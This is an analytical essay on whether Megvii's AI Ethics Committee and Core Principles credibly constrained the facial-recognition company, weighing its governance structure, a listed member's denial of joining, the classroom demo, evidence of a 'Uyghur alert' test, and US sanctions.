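# Was Megvii's AI Ethics Committee Credible?

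## What Megvii promised and how its ethics committee was meant to work

Megvii is a Beijing company that develops facial-recognition software and other products that interpret images. Three graduates of Tsinghua University, Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu, founded it in 2011. On 8 July 2019 the company published its "Core Principles of its AI Practice" (the Core Principles). On 25 August it filed a draft listing document (the Prospectus) with the Hong Kong stock exchange, and in it announced an AI Ethics Committee. Whether outsiders had good reason to believe that the principles or the committee constrained the company depends first on what Megvii promised.

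The company made its name in China with Face++, an online platform that other businesses use to add face recognition to their apps. Its clients included the police and Ant Financial, which used the technology in its Alipay payment app. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that police in more than 260 cities had used Megvii's software and that it had led to some 10,000 arrests. AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, noted that the figure of 260 cities does not match the 112 that Megvii disclosed. What Megvii called "city IoT" (internet of things), meaning networks of cameras and sensors for public safety and traffic management, brought in 73% of revenue in the first half of 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*, up from about 27% in 2016, according to AVCJ.

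Megvii needed investors in August 2019. It had lost 5.2 billion yuan (about $727 million) in six months, and it hoped to become the first of China's new AI companies to list in Hong Kong. It also faced the threat of US sanctions over surveillance in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Fortune (2019) presented the ethics committee as a response to the damage this controversy had done to Megvii's reputation. Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) reported Megvii's warning to investors that misuse of AI, "whether actual or perceived", could hurt its business.

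That timing leaves Megvii open to the charge of ethics washing, which means using the language or institutions of ethics to improve a company's reputation or hold off regulation without changing what the company does. A self-interested motive does not prove ethics washing, because a company can set up a committee to please investors and still follow its advice.

### Three uses of facial recognition

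Facial-recognition software usually turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. How the software then uses the template depends on the task.

In verification, a person claims to be a particular customer and looks into a phone, and the software accepts or rejects the claim by comparing their face with one stored template. Megvii handled about 2.4 million such requests a day in the first half of 2019, according to Dai's South China Morning Post article *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*.

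In a search, the software compares one face, perhaps from a street camera, with every template in a database such as a police watchlist. The person on camera doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the search. Larger databases also produce more false matches. Even if the software wrongly matches two strangers only once in 100,000 comparisons, searching a million templates will produce about ten false matches.

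Attribute labelling sorts faces into categories, such as age, sex or apparent ethnic group, without needing to identify anyone. Developers train a model on faces that people have already sorted, and the model then assigns new faces to the same categories. Software that labels faces by apparent ethnic group is ethnicity analytics, and a "Uyghur alarm" is a version that alerts the operator when it labels a face Uyghur. It can single out a person who is on no watchlist and whom nobody suspects of anything. Rules about consent and data storage matter a great deal for verification but may do little to restrain this kind of software.

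### The six Core Principles

Megvii (2019) set out six principles, which it said it had based on its own management standards.

| Principle | What Megvii wrote, in substance |
|---|---|
| Integrity | The company will obey the law and generally accepted ethical principles, and "we do not weaponize our technologies" |
| Human Oversight | People should be able to oversee AI systems and their decisions, and to step in if necessary |
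| Technical Robustness and Security | AI products should support accurate decisions and resist attack, with extensive testing and careful use |
| Fairness and Diversity | Developers should minimise systematic bias, and AI should be available to everyone regardless of race, gender or age |
| Accountability | Outside or internal reviewers should be able to audit AI products, and somebody should promptly acknowledge and address errors and harms |
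| Data and Privacy Protection | AI developers and operators must protect end users' personal information and store data securely |

Only the integrity principle is written as a first-person commitment by Megvii. The others mostly describe how AI or its developers "should" behave, without specifying who at the company is responsible for ensuring that they do. For example, the accountability principle does not specify an auditor or a deadline for correcting errors.

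The promise about weapons is the firmest in the document, but it does not define a weapon. A reader could take it to rule out only guided munitions, or any use of the software to oppress people. Biometric Update's *Megvii commits to guard against weaponization of facial recognition technology* took the broader view, describing a commitment against weaponising AI in mass surveillance. Megvii's sentence does not mention surveillance, and selling camera systems for public safety was already the company's largest business. The promise is also about what "we" will do, which would not include misuse by a police force that buys the software.

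The fairness principle does not exclude ethnicity analytics, because it covers only biased results and unequal access. A program that labelled Uyghur faces as accurately as all others would have no systematic bias in the technical sense, and a company could offer it to customers of every race. The integrity principle provides a better textual argument against such a product, since sorting people by ethnicity for the police arguably breaches "generally-accepted ethical principles". The text does not settle whether it does, so somebody would have to make that judgment.

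Other principles have similar gaps. A police officer watching the screen would satisfy the demand for human oversight. The privacy principle protects "end users", a term that fits a person unlocking a phone much better than a passer-by filmed by a street camera.

The Chinese document may have been more exact than the English. Shang (2019), in *Megvii Publishes "AI Application Criteria", Becoming Industry Rule Maker*, wrote that it gave specific standards and responses under each heading, but the article's one example, that AI should develop under human supervision to protect the public from security risks, is no more precise.

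Shang also counted six headings, whereas Dai found eight core principles in the Prospectus. finews.asia's *Chinese AI Firm Assures Ethics With Standalone Section in IPO Prospectus* repeated the figure of eight. Neither article lists them all. Megvii may have added two principles or split some of its double headings, such as "Fairness and Diversity"; Dai lists diversity by itself. The figure may also come from confusion with a government document, the eight principles that a national committee on AI governance issued in June 2019. All the principles Dai names match headings from July, so the discrepancy doesn't suggest that the Prospectus text was substantially stronger.

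### From an employee's concern to the board

Broad principles can still constrain a company if some body applies them to particular cases. Press accounts of the Prospectus describe the following procedure:

1. An employee who suspects an impropriety, an irresponsible act or a violation raises it "confidentially" with the AI Ethics Committee. Dai describes this as a whistleblowing procedure.
2. The committee, which Quartz said had external members, reviews the matter. Its remit covered ethical issues in the AI industry as well as in Megvii. The accounts do not explain how it would investigate, or whether it could demand documents.
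3. The committee submits recommendations to management, according to Biometric Update.
4. The board receives a briefing on the committee's decisions and recommendations. Dai's wording suggests that the company gives this briefing, which leaves open whether committee members could address the directors themselves.

These accounts do not say that the committee could stop a sale or withdraw a product, that it had a budget or a duty to publish findings, or that management had to explain why it had rejected a recommendation. They describe no way for people outside the company to complain, although most of the people on camera in a city system are outsiders. The only ways they describe for a concern to reach the committee are an employee's report and the committee's own monitoring. They mention no requirement for salespeople to refer a sensitive police contract to the committee before signing it.

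Yin Qi both ran the management that received the committee's recommendations and chaired the board that received the briefing. The details come from CITIC Securities' *关于旷视科技有限公司首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复* (2021), a written reply to questions from the Shanghai stock exchange. Megvii had turned to Shanghai after its Hong Kong application lapsed following US sanctions, as BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba-Backed Chinese AI Startup Megvii Files for Shanghai IPO* reported. According to the reply, the three founders and their nominees had held at least half the board seats throughout the previous three years. Under an agreement of May 2019, the other two founders had to vote with Yin if the three could not agree. Founder control of this kind is common in young technology companies, but at Megvii it meant that the committee, which had only advisory powers, had to persuade Yin to act on its recommendations.

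Megvii's descriptions of the committee then changed. In the 2021 reply, it is one of five committees under the board, alongside those for audit, corporate governance, nominations and pay, which is a higher rank than adviser to management. Less than a year later, Megvii wrote in its *Personal Information and Privacy Protection Policy* (2022) that it had established the committee "in the form of an independent external consultant" to work with management.

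The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A board committee normally consists of directors and acts with authority delegated by the board, while a consultant gives advice that the client may ignore. Perhaps outside advisers and directors sat on the same committee, but the privacy policy does not explain the arrangement. External members might have been freer to criticise, but their status alone would not have given them access to contracts or a say in them.

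The committee's founding date is uncertain. Fortune wrote in late August 2019 that Megvii was still setting it up, but Yin later dated the company's AI "governance committee", presumably the same body, to July. In August 2025, Megvii's *Responsible AI* page contained a general statement of good intentions and did not mention a committee, though that omission alone does not show that Megvii had dissolved it.

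### The customer covenant

Megvii's other safeguard was to require customers to promise not to use its technology for "any illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringement of human rights", according to the Prospectus as quoted by Quartz. The terms of use for Face++ contained the same promise. Finews.asia also quoted Megvii as saying that its contracts were "structured to guard against weaponization and misuse of our technology".

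On paper this goes further than the Core Principles, because it mentions human rights and is a contract term, which a company can in principle enforce by ending the contract. A ban on illegal use alone would have restrained police very little where the law authorises the surveillance, so any further restraint depends mostly on the terms "inappropriate" and "human rights", which the quoted passages do not define. The passages also do not describe how Megvii would detect a breach or respond to one.

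AVCJ found a more practical problem in the Prospectus. Most customers of the city business were system integrators, which combine equipment from several suppliers and install it for a government or business. When Megvii signed a contract with an integrator, it recognised the integrator as its customer "instead of the relevant end-user". A police bureau that bought Megvii's software through an integrator might therefore have made no promises to Megvii.

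Megvii could have closed this gap by requiring integrators to obtain the same promise from their own clients, but the published accounts do not mention such a requirement. AVCJ described these only as potential transparency issues and reported Megvii's assurance that it checked its supply chains and would refuse customers who used the technology to abuse civil or human rights. Still, the covenant was least certain to reach the final user in the business that produced nearly three-quarters of Megvii's revenue.

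### The company's own case

In his letter to investors, Yin wrote, "These are real policies, not mere words," but conceded that "challenges remain and these are early days". He also argued that AI's ethical problems were not unique to China or to Megvii.

Yin gave a more hard-headed reason at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020. He said that AI was colliding with ethics and law in many places, and that a company that failed to defuse these "time bombs" could face destruction (Xinmin Weekly, 2020). This is a serious argument for believing Megvii, because a firm that expects misconduct to ruin it has a selfish motive to listen to its ethics committee. But the incentive covers only the dangers management has in mind. Yin said the most important problem was who holds the rights to facial data, along with the resulting contracts and lawsuits. Such disputes threaten a company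 that verifies bank customers' identities. The magazine's account of his remarks does not mention police use, where the customer may want the very function that critics object to.

In its reply to the Shanghai exchange, Megvii said that in 2019 it had issued an AI code of conduct that all employees had to follow. It later included an appeal for the correct use of AI with its products, obtained international certification for its privacy management and helped to draft national standards. Much of this concerned data security. The measure most relevant to ethnicity analytics was a plan to screen products at the idea stage by asking whether their use would be fair and free of discrimination. In 2021, nearly two years after announcing the committee, Megvii told the exchange that it was still exploring how to set up this screening.

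The best evidence that the committee did some work comes from CITIC Securities, the bank sponsoring the Shanghai listing. CITIC reported that it had read the committee's minutes, examined internal ethics rules and interviewed Chinese experts on AI governance. It concluded that Megvii had effective internal controls on AI ethics. A sponsor has reason to check such things, because regulators can punish it for false statements, but it also wants the share sale to go ahead. CITIC's account confirms that minutes existed, but does not give the number of meetings or name a product or contract that the committee had changed.

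## What outsiders found when they checked the committee

An ethics committee can keep minutes and still have no effect on its company, so researchers who study these committees, mostly at American technology companies, have looked for signs that they limit what the company does. Their criticisms suggest four tests for Megvii's committee: independent members, power over decisions, published results, and cases in which following ethical advice cost the company money.

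### How critics test a corporate ethics body

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argued that company ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects, so executives can take the advice that suits them and ignore the rest. Green drew on an ethnographic study of Silicon Valley in which companies were looking for ethical practices they could adopt but had not yet adopted. He interpreted this as a search for reforms that would require very little of them.

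A costly decision is especially good evidence, because a company that cares only about its reputation will readily publish principles but has much less reason to turn down a profitable contract. Green uses Google as an example of what can happen when ethics and profit conflict. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, a technology central to the company's business. Google objected that the paper ignored recent technical advances, and it later fired both of them.

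Bietti (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, a journal special issue that Green edited, argued that an ethics board needs both members with varied backgrounds and decisions that can constrain what the company does for profit. She noted that Microsoft's AI ethics board does not disclose the reasons for its decisions, so outsiders cannot judge them. In an example that bears directly on Megvii, she considered a facial-recognition program that is less accurate on black faces. An ethics board that is allowed to ask only for better accuracy cannot raise the more important question of whether the police should use the program at all.

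Publishing the members' names at least lets people object. In 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI, and 2,556 of its employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, who had campaigned against LGBT rights. Google abandoned the whole council about a week after announcing it.

A company's language is weaker evidence. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined whether OpenAI's public writing treated ethics as a "reputational asset" or a "binding constraint". The researchers found the word "ethics" or a close relative in only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website, and 11 of those used it just once. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. They concluded that OpenAI had narrowed ethics to technical risk, and that accountability has to come from outside the company. But word counts cannot show how OpenAI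 makes decisions, and a company could restrain itself in the name of safety. Megvii put "ethics" in its committee's name, but that is no better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's use of "safety".

Some scholars think the critics go too far. Green described a dispute that began in December 2019, when Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, wrote that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley campaign against legally enforceable limits. Opponents replied that Ochigame had overlooked the scholars and activists who use ethics to expose harmful technology. Others agreed with Ochigame and said they had never considered their own critical work part of "AI ethics".

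Bietti argued that people should reject ethics washing without falling into "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing ethics altogether. Anyone who calls a surveillance product wrong, or calls for a law against it, is already making a moral argument. Bietti also accepted that some companies do work to make their internal ethics bodies independent. She mentioned the board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, which recognised that facial recognition needed public oversight.

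This reply is a good reason to examine Megvii's committee before dismissing it. Failing one test would not prove bad faith, since a sincere committee may have no veto, and confidentiality may keep it from naming customers. The committee fairly clearly fails the test of power, because by Megvii's own description it could only make recommendations. Judging its independence and results requires evidence from other sources.

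### The listed member who says he never joined

Megvii's committee at first looked independent because it had external members. Quartz's *Chinese AI startup Megvii files for Hong Kong listing amid protests* reported that the prospectus described the committee as already set up. The people listed included Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of Schneider Electric, a large French maker of electrical equipment. His career would not have depended on Megvii, and he could have resigned publicly if the company had ignored him.

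IPVM, a US research publication on the video-surveillance industry, contacted Lagarrigue in 2020 and quoted his answer in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), an article mainly about Huawei's testing of Megvii software. Lagarrigue denied any relationship with Megvii. He said the company had approached him in mid-2019 and that he had declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled".

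His account is difficult to fit with the others:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | Megvii invites Lagarrigue to join, by his account to IPVM |
| July 2019 | Megvii sets up its AI governance committee, according to Yin Qi's later statement in Xinmin Weekly (2020) |
| 25 August 2019 | Megvii files the Prospectus, which lists Lagarrigue as a member |
| 27 August 2019 | Fortune reports that Megvii "is setting up" the committee |
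| Later in 2019 | Lagarrigue declines, and by his account the committee has still not assembled |

"Later in the year" most naturally means the autumn. If so, Megvii told investors in August that a planned committee already existed and that Lagarrigue, who had only been invited, was a member. Lagarrigue could also have declined before 25 August. Megvii would then have had time to assemble the committee before filing, but it would have listed him after he had refused. Either way, if Lagarrigue is right, the committee did not exist in August as Megvii described it.

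Part of this could have an innocent explanation. Megvii may have formally created the committee in July and planned to convene it later, which would fit both Yin's date and Fortune's wording. Somebody at Megvii may have mistaken a polite reply for an acceptance. The Prospectus was also a draft, which the company could have corrected before selling any shares. It sold none in Hong Kong, and its application lapsed in February 2020, according to The Standard's *Megvii denies giving up on HK but eyeing Star*. But readers of the draft in August 2019 had no reason to suspect that one listed member had not agreed to serve.

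The Hong Kong exchange questioned Megvii that November. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Giant Megvii Faces HKEX Queries on IPO Application* (2019) reported that the company had met the exchange's listing committee and needed to address its concerns before the share sale could go ahead. Campaigners were also circulating a letter that accused Megvii of breaking the listing rules by disclosing too little about the risk of sanctions, a separate matter from who sat on the ethics committee.

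Lagarrigue's statement is one person's account, given about a year after the events. He also had a motive to distance himself from Megvii, because the US government had sanctioned the company in October 2019. Still, he was in a good position to know whether he had joined a committee, and Megvii could easily have disproved a false denial by producing his acceptance. IPVM's article included a reply from Megvii, but the reply dealt only with the labelling of ethnic groups, and IPVM did not make clear whether it had asked the company about Lagarrigue. Megvii does not appear to have answered him publicly since. Yin said that the committee dated from July 2019, but he said this five months before IPVM published the story, so he was not responding to Lagarrigue's denial.

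IPVM did not name any of the other listed members. Their accounts might show whether Megvii made a single mistake in its list or also listed others who had not joined.

### The classroom images

An early occasion for ethical advice came about a week after Megvii filed the Prospectus, when a photograph spread online in China showing the company's software analysing teenagers' behaviour in a classroom. Zhao (2019) explained in *AI Startup Megvii Gets Knuckles Rapped over Class Monitoring Demo* that the product could count how often a student raised a hand and use face and body movements to estimate how often the student paid attention to the teacher.

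Many Chinese internet users complained angrily that Megvii was endangering students' privacy and their freedom to experience school in their own way. The author and film blogger Chu Hanchen wrote on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that history would never honour a company that wanted to control the feelings of millions of teenagers. Intellectuals, a leading Chinese popular science platform, reposted the comment.

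Megvii replied on Weibo that the photograph showed a product demonstration and that its education products were meant to keep schools safe. The first point helps the company, because the photograph was not proof that Megvii was monitoring an ordinary class. But the demonstration still advertised what the software could do, and safety does not explain why a school would need to measure attention. Zhao noted that Megvii did not respond directly to the privacy concerns and had switched off comments under its post.

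*School software sparks privacy worries* (Cao, Zhao and Xu, 2019) quoted an unnamed person in the AI industry who thought schools had good intentions, such as preventing bullying. This person believed market forces had made many of the products "go bad" as companies rushed to add detailed monitoring of students. An ethics committee with real influence could have resisted that pressure by telling Megvii to remove the attention feature, or at least explain it.

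Neither Zhao nor Cao and colleagues reported that the ethics committee was involved or that the product changed. This is only weak evidence for Lagarrigue's claim that the committee had not yet assembled, because companies usually answer a public outcry through their press office, and a committee could have given advice in private.

The government responded more visibly. On 5 September 2019, China's education ministry promised to limit and regulate facial recognition in schools, as Global Times reported in *Top education authority pledges to limit use of facial recognition systems* (2019). The immediate cause was a picture of a college testing such a system, so Megvii's demonstration was not solely responsible. Xu (2019) reported in *Chinese Ministry Recommends Caution After Facial Recognition Enters Classrooms* that the ministry had also assigned experts to study the subject.

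Bietti saw outside pressure in America too. In June 2020, IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. She attributed the decision to political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not to IBM's internal ethics process. If public anger or a ministry's warning can change a company's plans, a change of plan does not by itself show that an ethics committee was responsible.

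### The research institute and its ten controversies

On 8 January 2020, Megvii announced an AI governance research institute, which would study problems common to AI companies around the world and discuss them with academics and the public. Finet (2020), a Hong Kong financial news service, reported the announcement and the institute's first publication, a list of ten recent AI controversies.

The list is more than advertising, because some entries were awkward for a facial-recognition company. One described a professor's lawsuit against a Hangzhou wildlife park that had made face recognition compulsory for annual pass holders. Another covered California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, including both critics' fears for civil liberties and police chiefs' objections. Zeng Yi, a prominent AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, commented publicly on two of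 the cases.

Another entry concerned a 2017 Stanford study in which researchers trained software to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. The institute warned of the danger in countries where homosexuality is illegal, and quoted a psychologist who said that judging people by their appearance could be disastrous. The same worry applies to ethnicity analytics, so by January 2020 people at Megvii understood the objection well enough to publish it.

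But they did not apply it to the surveillance of Uyghurs, and the list omitted Xinjiang. A Chinese company could hardly have criticised government policy there in public, so the omission is weak evidence of what the institute's staff believed.

The absence of the classroom images is harder to excuse. The list did include a November 2019 controversy in which pupils at a primary school in Zhejiang wore another company's headbands, which supposedly measured their concentration. Megvii had faced a very similar complaint two months earlier. Chinese media had already covered that complaint, so mentioning it would have revealed no secret.

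The announcement described research and discussion, but gave the institute no role in approving Megvii's products or contracts. It also presented the ethics committee as a way to consult "all sectors of society" on the healthy development of AI. Megvii had told investors that the committee would review employees' reports of misconduct, which is a much more specific task. Publishing the list probably required little of the company. By Green's standard, it is evidence that Megvii was interested in ethics, but not that the company restrained itself.

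### What the committee changed

In 2021 the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, reviewed how Chinese companies were putting their AI principles into practice. The review, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, gave Megvii some credit as one of the few companies to create an internal body to oversee its principles. It said Chinese companies' work on AI ethics represented "good-faith intentions", though mostly without concrete measures to carry them out. MERICS also noted that a listed member of Megvii's committee denied having joined, and found it unclear what changes, "if any", the committee had made.

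That judgment is cautious, and it does not show that the committee did nothing. MERICS was surveying a whole industry and did not report seeing the minutes that CITIC Securities had read.

MERICS also explained why change would be difficult. The Chinese government supports AI companies through its policies and is often one of their biggest customers, so a company that followed advice to refuse police work could lose both sales and political support. MERICS recognised that companies also have an incentive to deal with risks before they cause a backlash, as Yin had stressed. But Uyghurs had far less power than other Chinese consumers to cause one.

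A refused police contract would be the best evidence that the committee mattered. Neither IPVM nor MERICS reported one, and neither described a published decision or a member's resignation. Lagarrigue's refusal does not count as a protest, because the answer IPVM quoted did not include a reason. Megvii may have turned customers away in private and may have had a duty not to name them. It could still have published how many reports the committee received and how many products it altered, without identifying anyone.

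According to Caixin Global, Megvii had openly warned investors in the Prospectus that it could not promise its measures against misuse "will always be effective". Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one was accurate. It also increased the need for figures on how the safeguards had performed.

### Whether the committee is still active

In June 2026 Megvii's website still described the committee as a working body. Its *Leader and Practitioner in AI* page stated that the committee and an "AI Ethics Research Institute", presumably the one announced in 2020, dealt with AI governance and "the regulation of Megvii's own conduct". This goes further than the January 2020 description because it includes control over the company itself. However, the passage mentioned no members or decisions, and Megvii may have written it years earlier and left it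 online. Like the company's vaguer page on responsible AI, it is equally compatible with an active committee that works in private and one that no longer meets.

In November 2024 the carmaker Lifan Technology appointed Megvii's CEO, Yin Qi, as its chairman. Sun (2024), in *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology*, reported signs that Megvii's application to list in Shanghai might halt. That application had led the exchange to ask about AI ethics and CITIC to read the committee's minutes. Without a planned share sale, Megvii has much less reason to show outsiders the minutes.

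## The promises set against the Xinjiang record

Police surveillance of Uyghurs was the hardest case for Megvii's principles and its committee. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that police in Xinjiang feed data from phones, identity cards, vehicles and electricity meters into a system that flags people as suspicious, often for lawful behaviour such as failing to "socialize with neighbors". Officials then decide whom to detain. *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2021) cited estimates that the authorities had arbitrarily detained between 1 million and 1.8 million Uyghurs and members of other minorities since 2017. IPVM noted that in 2022 the UN human rights office found the region's surveillance "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory". The Chinese government says that the camps offer voluntary training and that its use of facial recognition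 does not target any ethnic group.

Most of the evidence about Megvii concerns its conduct before July 2019, when it published the Core Principles and, by Yin Qi's account, set up the committee. This evidence can show what kind of product the committee needed to examine and whether the company later described its past accurately, but it cannot show that the committee failed.

### The police app

The best-known accusation against Megvii turned out to be wrong. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019), Human Rights Watch wrote that the app Xinjiang officials use to communicate with the surveillance system relied on Megvii's technology to match faces with photo identification. Human Rights Watch had obtained a copy of the app and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The log-in function contained code from Megvii's Face++. If the accusation had been true, Megvii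 would have been supplying part of the system that flags people for possible detention.

Megvii contacted Human Rights Watch, which examined the software again and found that the Face++ code was "inoperable". The app contained the code but had never actively used it, according to Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*. In its June 2019 correction, Human Rights Watch said that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in developing the app, as Dai reported in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*. The mistake may have occurred because the researchers had no username or password and studied the app without logging in, and an app can contain code that never runs.

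Human Rights Watch stood by its recommendations, which it said applied to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang. That is a reasonable position on policy, but it isn't evidence about Megvii, and the app should no longer count against the company. The New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of "Re-education" Technologies in Northwest China* also now carries a correction, which says that SenseTime, not Megvii, openly admitted its software was used in Xinjiang.

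The episode does show a weakness in the customer covenant. Megvii said it had licensed Face++ to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiary developed the app. According to the Press Herald, Megvii said the licence covered e-government services, such as paying bills. It also said it did not know why its code was in the police app. The licence may not explain how the code got there, but by its own account Megvii could not trace where its software had gone, so it would have struggled to enforce a promise about how customers used it.

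### The first reports of Uyghur recognition

A month before the Human Rights Watch report, Mozur's New York Times article *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans* described police forces across China using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs. It named Megvii, Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk among the companies behind the software. Mozur relied on five people with direct knowledge of the systems, who remained anonymous because they feared retribution, and on police databases, procurement documents and company advertising. The Times found that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018.

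This is strong evidence that the practice existed, but weaker evidence about Megvii, because the most detailed documents involved other companies. In the city of Sanmenxia, a database generated by Yitu's software had a field called "rec_uygur", which was set to 1 when the software classified someone as Uyghur. This happened 2,834 times in about half a million attempted identifications. CloudWalk's website advertised an alarm that would go off if the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days.

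The most specific claim about Megvii came from one anonymous person, who said its employees had been warned that discussing ethnic targeting in public was sensitive. If that is accurate, people at the company knew about the subject and knew it could embarrass them. Megvii replied that it focused on "commercial not political solutions" and cared about the safety of individuals, "not about monitoring groups". In that reply, the company described its purpose but did not deny that its software could label a face Uyghur.

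### The "Uyghur alert" test

Much better evidence appeared in December 2020. IPVM had found a report on Huawei's website, marked confidential and dated 8 January 2018, about a joint test by Huawei and Megvii. It shared the report with The Washington Post, which published a story on it (Harwell and Dou, 2020). Huawei had provided the cameras, servers and cloud platform, and Megvii the facial-recognition software. The report listed dozens of the software's "basic functions". The software "passed" the test for one of these, "Uyghur alert", and also passed a test of determining a person's "ethnicity".

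In The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says*, IPVM's president, John Honovich, explained that Megvii's software would generate the alarm and send it to Huawei's system, where police or other operators could review it and respond.

The test was meant to check that the software worked with Huawei's equipment. A pass shows that the alert existed and ran, but not that it recognised Uyghurs reliably. Honovich doubted that any company's software could do so even in perfect conditions. IPVM had reported in 2019 that draft government guidelines from 2017 required only 70% accuracy. Suppose that software labels 70% of Uyghurs and 70% of other people correctly, and that one passer-by in 100 is Uyghur. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 70 of the 100 Uyghurs and 2,970 other people, so almost 98% of its alarms would be false. The Core Principles called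 for AI that supports accurate decisions, so the committee could have objected to such a product even before considering discrimination.

Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii said, "Our solutions are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups," and would not discuss the document on the record. Neither company denied that it was genuine.

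Megvii's denial is hard to reconcile with a function called "Uyghur alert". An alert for one named minority has to be built deliberately, because developers must train the software to separate that group from everyone else and somebody must decide that the operator should receive an alarm. The most charitable reading of the denial is that Megvii was describing its products as a whole, in which ethnicity was one feature among dozens.

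The document did not show that any police force used the alert. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face-recognition product and mentioned that the two companies had completed compatibility testing, but IPVM could not determine whether that product was the same software.

The test took place about 18 months before Megvii set up the committee, so the committee could not have prevented it. The committee could have asked later whether the alert was still in the software, and recommended removing it. Megvii's replies to IPVM and to the broadcaster CNBC mentioned neither a review nor a withdrawal. If the committee had got the alert removed, Megvii could have given a much better answer in December 2020 by saying that it had tested the function in 2018 and had since dropped it on ethical advice. Its failure to say so suggests, but does not prove, that no such review took place. Lawyers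 might have advised against admitting that the function ever existed, and a Chinese company takes a political risk if it publicly disowns a police tool.

### A patent application and the years after 2019

In June 2019, weeks before it published the Core Principles, Megvii applied for a patent on a way to relabel photographs of faces that had the wrong tags in a database. Wrong tags train recognition software to make the wrong distinctions. The possible categories in the application included "Han, Uighur, non-Han, non-Uighur and unknown", according to BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*. Ethnicity was only an example of how the method might work, and companies patent many things they never sell.

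The patent application is still the most useful evidence about the committee's early work, because it was pending throughout the committee's first year and a half. Megvii did not say it would withdraw the application until January 2021, after IPVM had found it and the BBC had asked about it. The committee may never have seen it. The committee relied partly on employees to raise concerns, and engineers and patent lawyers may not have thought the application worth reporting. But by then the US government had sanctioned Megvii over the treatment of Uyghurs, and searching the company's own filings for the word "Uighur" would have been an obvious precaution.

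Megvii told the BBC that the wording was "open to misunderstanding". It also admitted that in the past it had concentrated on commercial development and "lacked appropriate control of our marketing, sales, and operations materials", and said it was taking measures to correct this. The admission concerns documents rather than products, and Megvii did not specify which years it meant.

Megvii made its clearest promise on the subject in the same statement, saying that it had never developed "racial- or ethnic-labelling solutions" and would not develop or sell them in future. The promise rules out ethnicity analytics, which the Core Principles never did. The claim about the past conflicts with the 2018 test, unless "solutions" means only complete products, not functions within them.

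It is uncertain whether Megvii kept the promise, but demand for Uyghur recognition continued. IPVM's 2019 investigation identified 12 government projects in China that required it, including three from September or October 2019, after Megvii had announced its committee. The procurement documents did not show who supplied the software. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* reported that a county in Hainan awarded a contract specifying Uyghur detection as late as December 2022, though with equipment from the camera maker Hikvision.

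Some researchers think a company cannot sell to the Chinese police without supplying ethnicity detection. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that police video networks have to be able to detect ethnicity, so any supplier would have to meet that requirement. Charles Rollet of IPVM made much the same argument in Asher-Schapiro's *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*. This may not be true of every company, since an integrator could buy the ethnicity function from one supplier and ordinary face matching from another. But Megvii would probably have lost some police contracts by keeping its promise. None of these investigations identified a Uyghur alarm that Megvii sold after July 2019, and none found that it had removed the one from 2018.

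### The sanctions and the Hong Kong listing

The US government sanctioned Megvii twice. On 9 October 2019 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, together with seven other companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the official notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), that all 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. After the listing, suppliers needed a licence to sell goods covered by US export rules to Megvii, and officials would normally refuse one for most items.

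The notice provides limited evidence about Megvii. Officials may list an organisation if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved in activities against US interests, or is at significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than proof in court. The notice gave one general reason for all 28 organisations and did not describe anything that Megvii had done. It also appeared only three months after the Core Principles, so any facts behind it probably predated the committee.

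Megvii answered that there were "no grounds" for the decision. It told Fortune (2019) that projects in Xinjiang had brought in around 1% of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. These figures deserve some weight because they suggest that Xinjiang was never an important market for the company. However, they do not settle the question of Uyghur recognition, because police outside Xinjiang were also buying it. All 12 projects that IPVM found were outside Xinjiang, and TechNode (2019) noted that Megvii supplied public security bureaus around China.

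The U.S. Treasury was more specific on 16 December 2021, when it barred Americans from trading in the company's publicly traded securities. It said that a Megvii subsidiary had developed "customized software" for surveillance of ethnic minorities, including a program that could recognise Uyghurs and send automated alarms to the authorities. Megvii called the allegations "ungrounded", according to the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions DJI and AI firms including Megvii*.

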